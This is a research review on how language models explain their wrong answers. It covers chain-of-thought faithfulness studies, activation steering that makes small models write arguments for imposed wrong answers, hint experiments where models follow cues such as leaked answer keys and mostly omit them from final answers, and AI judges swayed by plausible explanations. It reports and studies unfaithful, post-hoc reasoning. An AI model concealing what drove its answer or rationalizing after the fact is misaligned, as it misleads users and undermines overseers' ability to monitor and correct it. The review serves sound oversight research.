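About 39% of incorrect steps were in explanations of right answers, so a false statement is fairly weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. A false statement in a critical step is much stronger evidence, because such mistakes are about six times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. Scoring only the explanations of right answers would give just the top row, which isn't enough to make either comparison.

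Correct-only scoring also leaves out good reasons that accompany wrong answers. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a case in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but gave the wrong answer. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) counted how often something similar happens when models choose reasons instead of writing them. Eight models answered questions about what people know, believe or feel by picking one combination of an answer and a reason. All eight picked the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. Llama-3.1-8B did the first 23.8% of the time, which a correct-only score would leave out, and the second 13.0% of the time, which it would include. Another AI model had written the reasons, so this shows only that recognizing a good reason does not guarantee a right answer.

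### When scoring only right answers is harmless

Correct-only scoring does no harm when nobody will rely on an explanation of a wrong answer. The clearest case is teaching from a known answer. In a separate task, Yao and colleagues give a model the final diagnosis along with the images and ask it to write a teaching note for trainees. Since the diagnosis is given, there are no wrong diagnoses to leave out, and the score only has to measure how well the note explains the right one. Correct-only scoring is also harmless if a reliable check, such as an answer key, removes every wrong answer before anyone sees the explanations.

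Researchers can also use explanations of known answers as training material. Lee and colleagues told large models whether each image was persuasive and asked them to explain why, then trained smaller models on the results. In a sample of these explanations, at least 98% supported the given label, but only 80% to 86% were grounded in what the image showed. Scoring this material on right answers alone makes sense because every explanation is meant to support a known label. It makes less sense for the smaller models, which have to judge new images without being told the label and get about a quarter of them wrong.

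## How do models explain their wrong answers?

Models' explanations of wrong answers look worse than their explanations of right ones, but it is less clear that they misreport the model's reasoning more often. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged nearly 1,200 chains of thought and called 52% of those with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Part of this gap probably comes from annotators noticing bad arguments, and a measure based on the model's behaviour shows no consistent difference. These studies cover explanations that models give with their answers, before anyone tells them they were wrong.

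### Four kinds of explanation

In the hypothetical torn-aorta case, we could stipulate what led the model to its answer. With real errors, researchers usually have to infer the cause. Models give four kinds of explanation for their errors: a faithful account of a mistaken step, invented support, reasons that do not lead to the answer, and an argument for an answer the model had already settled on.

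A faithful account of a mistaken step is the hardest to document, because it takes evidence about the model as well as a wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues give a possible example, in which GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. Its explanation named her short time there, under two years, as the strongest reason. When the researchers changed her record to three to five years and gave her a postgraduate degree, the model predicted that she would stay. A reader of the explanation would expect that change, so the explanation was probably faithful. If the employee in fact stayed, it was probably a faithful account of a misjudgment. The paper does not include her actual outcome, but GPT-5.2 got about 40% of these employee questions wrong.

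Invented support consists of false facts that make the answer look justified. Cox and colleagues pushed a small model towards the wrong answer on a sports question, and it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Without the push, it stated a true fact and answered correctly. Models also invent support for right answers. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a model had to name a New Yorker who became famous in the 1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chose "Goetz", but described someone biting a man on a subway train. Bernhard Goetz became notorious for shooting four people on a subway train.

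Sometimes a model's stated reasons do not lead to its answer. Shen and colleagues describe a case where a model had to pick the main point of a passage criticizing public ancestor-worship ceremonies for lacking guidance and standards. In its reasoning, the model identified the need for better regulation as the core issue, which matches the official answer. It then chose an option about promoting traditional culture, and the annotators flagged an unexplained leap.

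A case built for a fixed answer is an argument for a conclusion the model has already reached. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, the model had to name an ethnic group where people love dancing. The official answer is that there is no group in which everyone does, but the model chose the Irish. It dismissed the official answer for contradicting the question's premise, without considering whether the premise was true. The annotators wrote that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", though the text alone cannot show that the answer came first.

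These kinds overlap. A reader who knows the facts can spot invented support and mismatched reasons in the text, but identifying the other two requires knowing what happened inside the model. In one example from Cox and colleagues, a model reads that the golfer Mel finished above Ada and infers that Ada finished above Mel. The researchers were pushing the model towards the wrong answer, so it may have reversed the order to fit that answer, even though its explanation looks like a faithful report of a simple mistake.

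### Steering models to wrong answers

That example comes from an experiment by Cox and colleagues on whether models settle on an answer before they reason, and what they write when that answer is wrong. They tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, making simple logical deductions, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a statement about sports is plausible.

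As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these at the last point before the model began its reasoning. They averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average before "yes" answers − average before "no" answers

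The result, w, is a direction in activation space that points from "no" to "yes". The researchers scored 500 new questions per task by how closely the model's activations lined up with w. If the model has not yet formed an answer, a question it will answer "yes" should score higher than one it will answer "no" only half the time. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the "yes" question scored higher more than 90% of the time. The signal was weakest for logical deduction, the task on which writing out the reasoning helped most. The largest model's accuracy on that task rose from 65% without a chain of thought to 90% with one, which suggests that it worked out many of the answers as it wrote.

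The models could often give the same answer without their chain of thought, but a misleading argument could still change it. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with a misleading argument, answers to the anachronism questions changed 52% to 78% of the time.

Next, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of w to their activations as they wrote. Every answer that flipped was therefore wrong. Adding random directions of the same size also flipped some answers, but always fewer than w did. Those flips may have occurred because a strong enough disturbance makes a model guess.

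Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers. It judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In a random sample of 200 classifications, the results were:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

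In 47 cases, the explanation relied on invented, false premises, but its conclusion followed from them. In another 40, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One of these explanations includes the true premise that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, but concludes that "limes is the cheapest" is implausible. More than half of the sample had both false premises and an invalid conclusion. Some of this reasoning was barely coherent, and one defence of an action used the made-up word "choyevness". The five arguments that appeared sound were probably misclassified. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 texts again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

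The proportions are weak evidence about ordinary errors, partly because incoherent reasoning became more common as the researchers steered harder. They also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may sometimes have changed the "yes" or "no" directly. That could produce good reasoning followed by a wrong answer even in a model that had not decided beforehand. The experiment does show that a model can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer that researchers imposed on it. Cox and colleagues leave to future work whether models do the same when they start from a wrong belief of their own.

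The results may not carry over to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Cox and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, and found that steering had almost no effect and that the early signal was strong only for anachronisms. They suggest that such models work out their answers mostly in the written reasoning. If so, the reasoning should more often show where an error arose. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

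### Are explanations less faithful when the answer is wrong?

Shen and colleagues collected ordinary chains of thought, without steering. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two annotators judged each chain of thought separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not settle. The results were:

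| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Shen and colleagues describe the link between correctness and faithfulness as weak, with a correlation of 0.286 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Explanations of wrong answers were more than twice as likely to look unfaithful as explanations of correct answers, but the annotators still judged nearly half of the wrong-answer explanations to be faithful accounts of flawed reasoning.

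The gap could arise even if being wrong made no difference, because hard questions produce both more errors and more unfaithful explanations. On the logic questions, the annotators judged 18% of explanations unfaithful for easy questions and 38% for hard ones. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of explanations are unfaithful on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, whether the answer is right or wrong:

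| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 600, of which 120 unfaithful | 100, of which 20 unfaithful |
| Hard questions | 100, of which 50 unfaithful | 200, of which 100 unfaithful |
| All questions | 24% unfaithful | 40% unfaithful |

Combining questions of different difficulty creates a gap of 16 percentage points, although there is no gap at any single level of difficulty. Combining different models can have the same effect. Llama and Qwen, the two smaller open models, account for 141 of the 204 unfaithful explanations of wrong answers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers from the same model on equally hard questions.

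Shen and colleagues also conclude that models' explanations tend to reveal mistakes in logic and mathematics, but that models tend to fabricate plausible explanations when they lack knowledge. Their counts for wrong answers support this only slightly. The totals imply that the annotators judged 81 of 165 explanations unfaithful in logic and mathematics (49%), and 123 of 228 in biology and common misconceptions (54%).

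### Were the annotators detecting errors?

A model's decision process can't be observed in its explanation, so the annotators looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. They were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, and that an explanation could contain mistakes and still be faithful. But several of the eight signs they used also describe a bad argument, which is a failure of soundness in the terms used earlier. These signs include skipped steps, weak or irrelevant justification, and mostly incoherent reasoning.

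An argument for a wrong answer nearly always has a flaw somewhere. If a model's explanation accurately shows a leap in its reasoning, an annotator may count the leap as a skipped step. The same leap might get the same label when the answer happens to be right, but fewer right answers depend on such leaps.

Shen and colleagues tested automatic detectors, including a language model that looked only for faulty steps, and the results offer a way to check this. If faithfulness and soundness were unrelated, that detector's labels should have matched the annotators' no better than chance. The usual measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the unfaithful explanations and flags fewer faithful ones. The detector scored between 36.7 and 72.3, and beat random guessing for all four models on all four sets of questions.

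Shen and colleagues also compared the fault-finding detector with five methods that come closer to testing faithfulness. These methods change something, for example by adding a mistake to the reasoning or cutting it short, and check whether the model's answer changes. For Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, the detector matched the annotators' labels more closely than any of the five on every set of questions. For Gemini, at least one of the five did better on every set. These methods have weaknesses too, since changing an unimportant step reveals little. Still, the annotators' labels seem to track the quality of the argument at least as closely as its influence on the answer.

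Shen and colleagues conclude instead that errors and unfaithfulness are different things, because a second detector, asked to judge faithfulness directly, usually did better than the fault-finder. The two are different, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The second detector's instructions described much the same signs that the annotators used, which gave it an advantage in reproducing their labels.

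The annotators did not simply mark wrong answers as unfaithful, since they judged 189 explanations of wrong answers faithful and 185 explanations of right answers unfaithful. Some of those 185 labels are debatable. When asked what the word "coma" originally stood for, one model wrote that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it did not stand for anything. The annotators said this conclusion overturned the earlier reasoning without explanation, but a Greek origin is a good reason to think the word was never an abbreviation.

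The 52% and 23% are most safely read as how often explanations looked unfaithful to careful readers. Comparing right and wrong answers whose explanations contain similar faults would better test whether the annotators were detecting errors. If the gap between the two rates disappeared in that comparison, the faults would explain it.

### Measuring dependence on the written steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoid asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful. They ask whether the model depends on the steps that, according to the text, support its conclusions. First, a capable language model maps the reasoning by working out which earlier steps each new step needs. The researchers then look at the probabilities that the original model gives to each step, and to its final answer, in three situations:

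1. The model sees only the question.
2. It also sees the earlier steps that the map lists as support.
3. It sees the question and all the earlier steps.

The change in probabilities from the first situation to the second shows how much the model depends on the stated support. Any further change from the second to the third shows dependence on other steps, which the reasoning does not present as relevant. With D₂ for the first amount and D₁ for the second, the score is:

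unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

If the stated support accounts for 19 units of dependence and the other steps for 1, the unfaithfulness score is 1 out of 20, or 5%. The score can cover the whole response or only the final answer.

To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave models their own earlier answers, said an expert agreed with those answers, and told the models not to mention this. The score for the final answer should rise, because the model now has a hidden reason for giving that answer. For Qwen3-30B, the score rose on all three sets of questions, for example from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

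They then compared right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the chance that it has a lower score. A positive number means that wrong answers tended to be less faithful. The results for Qwen3-30B were:

| Questions | Whole response | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
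| MATH | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining several facts) | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The differences are small and not always in the same direction. A value of 0.19 means that, leaving ties aside, the wrong answer has the higher score about 59% of the time. On mathematics, wrong answers came with slightly less faithful reasoning overall but slightly more faithful final steps. On questions that combine facts, both differences were reversed. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and correctness across the five models they tested.

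Unfaithfulness was more closely related to uncertainty than to error. When the final answer depended more on steps the model hadn't cited as support, the model tended to spread its probability over more possible answers. This held for every model and set of questions. An unfaithful final step may therefore be a sign that the model is uncertain, but it is not a reliable sign that the answer is wrong.

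For Qwen3-30B, wrong answers also depended more than right ones on their stated support, with deltas of 0.25 to 0.53. A likely reason is that a model can predict many easy answers from the question alone, so the written steps add little. On harder questions it needs the steps, and a mistake in one makes the answer wrong too. The pattern was weaker in the other models, but where it holds, an overseer may learn more from the written reasoning about errors than about correct answers.

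The two studies measure different things on different questions, so these results do not directly contradict the annotators' judgments. The annotators looked for signs such as one-sided arguments and missing steps. Liu and colleagues measure how the steps affect one another, so their score gives little information about whether a model chose its answer from the question alone and wrote the steps to match. Their method also relies on another model to map the reasoning correctly. But if errors generally came with much less faithful reasoning, a measure that can detect a hidden reason should have shown it more consistently.

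### Hints that point to wrong answers

Researchers can learn more about what caused an answer if they supply the cause themselves. In a hint experiment, they ask a question normally, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to prompts and checking whether models' explanations mention them. The cues included a suggested answer and worked examples whose labels followed a pattern. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged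 it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Every hint pointed to one of the three incorrect options, chosen at random. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, so every answer in the results is wrong, except for a few where the answer key is mistaken. The study is therefore a large test of how models explain wrong answers, although Young does not present it as one.

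The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer to the suggested option 10,276 times, in about a third of the trials. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An explanation that acknowledges following a wrong hint faithfully describes a mistaken step, so models often give faithful accounts of such mistakes, at least when the cues are this obvious.

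The figure depends heavily on who does the judging. Young also used a second method, which accepted any explanation containing certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed most about social cues:

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
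| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the second method counts any mention of what the professor believes, even if the model then presents the answer as its own conclusion. Someone reading that explanation would know about the hint but not that the hint had decided the answer. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them, nearly twice the rate Chen, Benton and colleagues found, and Young suggests this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

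A user who sees only the final response would usually see just an argument for the wrong option, while an overseer with access to the reasoning could often see that the model had followed a bad cue. In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

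All the hints in Young's study pointed to wrong answers, so it cannot show whether models are less open about influences that lead them to wrong answers than about those that lead them to right ones. Cornish and Rogers compared harmful and helpful hints on logic puzzles. According to Young's summary, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. On that evidence, which covers one model and one type of puzzle, explanations were much more faithful when the influence was harmful, the opposite of the pattern in the annotators' judgments. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, so the model has to address it, while a helpful hint agrees with it and can go unmentioned.

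Hints also differ from ordinary causes of error. A model can easily mention a false statement in the question, but it may have more trouble identifying a mistaken belief or a habit of matching words. A model that often acknowledges hints may therefore still fail to reveal these other causes.

### Predicting behaviour from the explanation

Mayne and colleagues object that hint experiments only work on models that are misled by the hints, and the best models are misled less and less often. They propose the prediction test described earlier instead. Its score, normalized simulatability gain, measures how much an explanation improves a predictor's accuracy, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

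The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models acted as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points, or 34.7% of the possible 27.5. Across all the models, this share ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Most of this benefit did not require the model's own explanation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced it with a different company's model's explanation of the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain was larger with self-explanations in every model family, so they do contain some information that another model's explanations lack, but not much.

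Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. These percentages may overstate how often explanations cause wrong predictions, since an explanation counts as highly misleading even if all five predictors would have guessed wrong without it.

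None of these results is split by whether the model's answer was correct, so they don't show directly how informative the explanations of wrong answers were. But many of the answers were wrong. Six of the seven sets of questions have official answers, and even the best models got about a third of those questions wrong:

| Model | Right answers | Gain from explanations | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
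| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 34.7% | 7.7% |

Gemma 3 27B was wrong about half the time, yet its explanations helped predictors as much as those of GPT-5.2. This suggests, though only indirectly, that explanations of wrong answers carry some information about the model. The two models differ in many other ways, and the gains were measured partly on moral dilemmas that have no official answers.

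The closest thing to a split by correctness is a breakdown by the models' stated confidence. Explanations improved predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 points for medium and 4.5 points for low. But the low-confidence answers, whose explanations helped least, were right most often, 68% of the time compared with 57% for the high-confidence ones. Low confidence was rare, at about 2% of cases, and group averages cannot show what happened on individual wrong answers.

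Researchers could make the missing comparison by scoring the explanations of right and wrong answers separately on the six sets with official answers. But a wrong answer would not always mean faulty reasoning, because many of the questions require predictions, such as whether an employee will leave or a cancer will return, and a sensible prediction can turn out to be wrong.

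## Can an error be detected from the explanation?

Explanations often contain signs that an answer is wrong, but those signs are unreliable, and checkers miss many of them. When physicians read GPT-4's reasoning about medical cases, they found false logic behind 65% of its wrong diagnoses and 18% of its right ones. Explanations seem to be less useful to AI judges. On average, an explanation makes them more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

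An explanation can reveal an error even if it is unfaithful, as the invented scan in the torn-aorta example showed, so soundness matters more to a checker than faithfulness.

### False facts and answers that do not follow

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) ran an early test of whether a language model's errors can be detected from its explanations. They mainly tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the text given to the model, and consistent if the model's answer followed from it.

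In one example, the model was asked how many chapters an artist's best-known manga has. It wrote that the series has 64 chapters and answered 64, but that number belonged to a different series in the text, so the explanation was consistent with the answer but not factual. In another, the model correctly reported that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man, which made the explanation factual but inconsistent with the answer.

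The researchers used 250 questions from each of three datasets. One had artificial puzzles, such as working out who hangs out with a student from a list of short sentences. Another, adversarial HotpotQA, required combining facts from several paragraphs, with other paragraphs added as distractions. Software checked the facts in the puzzle explanations, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

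Their published percentages are enough to work out how often false facts accompanied wrong answers. For the puzzles with the answer first, 137 answers were right and 129 explanations were factual. In 224 cases the two matched, meaning a right answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a nonfactual one. Only one set of counts fits: 120 right and factual, 17 right and nonfactual, 9 wrong and factual, and 104 wrong and nonfactual. The same method gives the other rows:

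| Task and order | Wrong answers with a nonfactual explanation | Right answers with a nonfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer first | 104 of 113 (92%) | 17 of 137 (12%) |
| Puzzles, explanation first | about 44 of 104 (42%) | about 24 of 146 (16%) |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 68 of 115 (59%) | 9 of 135 (7%) |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 48 of 95 (51%) | 3 of 155 (2%) |

In the last row, 48 of the 51 explanations that contained a false fact came with wrong answers, so a false fact was almost conclusive evidence of an error. But a checker who looked only for false facts would have missed about half the errors, because the other 47 wrong answers had entirely factual explanations.

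Consistency between the explanation and the answer was sometimes the better clue. When the model explained the puzzles before answering, its answer did not follow from the explanation in about 55% of wrong cases and 21% of right ones. On e-SNLI, consistency was nearly useless, because only three of the model's 250 explanations failed to support the label it had chosen, although 95 of those labels were wrong. The raters in the study by Narang and colleagues judged much the same kind of consistency, and these results suggest that their ratings would have revealed almost no errors.

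Ye and Durrett also tried to use the signal automatically. On the puzzles, a program went through the model's five likeliest answers and took the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For the other datasets they trained a calibrator, a small formula that adjusts the model's probabilities:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

p is the model's own probabilities for the possible answers, v is a score for the explanation, and W and b are numbers learned from examples. Softmax turns the results into probabilities. v measured how many of the explanation's words also appeared in the source text. This is a crude measure of factuality, since an explanation that wrongly gives the manga series 64 chapters has only one wrong word. Even so, with 128 labeled examples, the calibrator raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 59.4% to 68.5%.

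### What a flaw tells a physician

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 diagnosed cases from US medical licensing questions by listing possible diagnoses and then narrowing them down. Two physicians on the research team read 100 of its explanations and marked inaccurate or illogical statements, without seeing the question, the right answer or whether GPT-4 had been right. They found false logic in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones.

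Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, meaning that a flaw is 3.6 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. The ratio shows how far a flaw should change a reader's mind:

odds of an error after finding a flaw = odds before × 3.6

With this prompt, GPT-4 got 22% of the full set of 498 questions wrong. At that error rate, 1,000 answers would divide as follows:

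| | Flaw found | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (220) | 143 | 77 |
| Right answers (780) | 140 | 640 |
| Share that are wrong | 50% | 11% |

Finding a flaw in the explanation raises the chance that the diagnosis is wrong from 22% to about half, and finding none lowers it to 11%. This would help a physician decide which diagnoses to examine more closely, but it is not enough to accept or reject one. Where errors are rarer, a diagnosis with a flawed explanation is less likely to be wrong.

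These figures are rough. If the 100 explanations had the same error rate as the full set, the 65% is based on only about 22 wrong answers. Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 false statements per right answer, which cannot be correct if 18% of right answers had at least one.

Because the question was hidden, the physicians could not have noticed an invented scan or a missing symptom, so a doctor with the patient's notes might catch more errors. But the physicians also could not work backwards from the right answer, as people sometimes do when they already know that something is wrong.

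Neither this study nor the one by Ye and Durrett measured how much the explanations helped checkers detect errors, because neither had them judge the same answers without the explanations. A physician might have doubted some of GPT-4's diagnoses from the patient's notes alone.

### AI judges with and without the explanation

Two studies from 2026 made this comparison with AI judges, which are language models asked to decide whether an answer is right without seeing the answer key. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges always saw the image, and sometimes also saw a post-hoc explanation or a chain of thought. Their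 average results were:

| What the judges saw | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Answer and post-hoc explanation | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 71.4% | 11.7% |

The judges became more lenient, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues used a standard measure called d′ ("d prime"):

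d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations raised the average d′ by less than 0.1, which could easily be chance.

The judges responded to what the explanations contained. Generic text unrelated to the question made them slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question raised their rejection rate for right answers by about 31 percentage points. Judges became more willing to accept an answer when the explanation argued for it. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding such an explanation led the judge to accept it 36% to 39% of the time.

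Two of the newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not follow the pattern. With post-hoc explanations, Luna rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer of the right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), which is what an overseer would want. But on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, explanations misled Luna too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strictest judges of wrong answers without explanations, and adding them changed its verdicts little.

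Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison on text. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 short factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Converting the published figures into miss rates and false-alarm rates gives:

| Judge | Miss rate, answer alone | Miss rate, with reasoning | False alarms, answer alone | False alarms, with reasoning |
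|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. Claude's verdicts were correct more often with the reasoning (84.0%) than without it (75.8%). But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became more suspicious would have looked better. If right and wrong answers counted equally, the reasoning would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%, and raised DeepSeek's from 73% to 76%. Like the judges in the image study, Claude mostly changed how readily it accepted any answer, though it became stricter and they became more lenient.

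The false-alarm rates are based on only 116 correct answers. The judges also had to give a verdict without working through the question first, so they may have used the reasoning less well than they could have.

A further experiment suggests that judges react to how orderly the reasoning looks. The researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of each chain of thought, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this run were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones.

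### Does the judge find the actual mistake?

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) guards against this in a test where some answers cite a document that has since been replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names that document and says it has been replaced. If it gives another reason, such as a problem with the document's content, the error counts as missed.

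Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, applied a similar rule to university-level mathematics. Experts checked 888 proofs written by AI models and recorded where each invalid proof went wrong. Other models then judged the same proofs, and the researchers compared their verdicts and reasons with the experts':

| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
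|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 caught the most invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections did not identify the real error. It also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious mistake. Claude missed 62% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the others were usually right. A rejection from Claude is much stronger evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of about 10 compared with 3.5 for GPT-5.5. However, its acceptance is weaker evidence that a proof is valid.

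These proofs were harder to judge than most because Kong and colleagues favored ones on which another model had given conflicting verdicts across repeated checks. Proofs also differ from the explanations discussed so far because the argument is itself the answer, so a judge never has to decide what to do about a right answer with a bad argument.

Judges can still miss errors when they check each step separately. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests judges on individual steps of difficult mathematics. GPT-5 did best overall, while weaker judges marked almost every step as correct. One small model, gpt-oss-20B, labeled steps well but was poor at finding the first error.

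Repeated checks help more. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if the judge did every time. On 94 proofs not used in training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only slightly, from 81% to 79%.

Combining different models may also help, because they make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A panel that rejected an answer whenever any member did would catch more errors, but it would also reject every correct answer that any member wrongly rejected.

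Many judges choose the better of two answers instead of marking one right or wrong, and they too can be right for bad reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this "spurious correctness". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human experts' reasons each judge also gave. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same advertisement as the expert. The expert gave four reasons, including that the other advertisement left out the product's name and broke a 100-character limit. The larger model, o3, gave three of the four, while o3-mini gave none and praised the emoji and layout instead.

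Even the best judges gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. This figure probably understates their ability somewhat, since a judge may give good reasons that the experts didn't write down.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted a known error in one answer of each pair. When judges chose the better answer, they identified the error in their stated reasons between 44% and 92% of the time, depending on the judge. The samples were so small that the true figure for the lowest-scoring judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could plausibly be from 11% to 78%. Like evaluations that score a model's explanations only when its answers are correct, this measure covers a judge's reasons only when its verdict is right.

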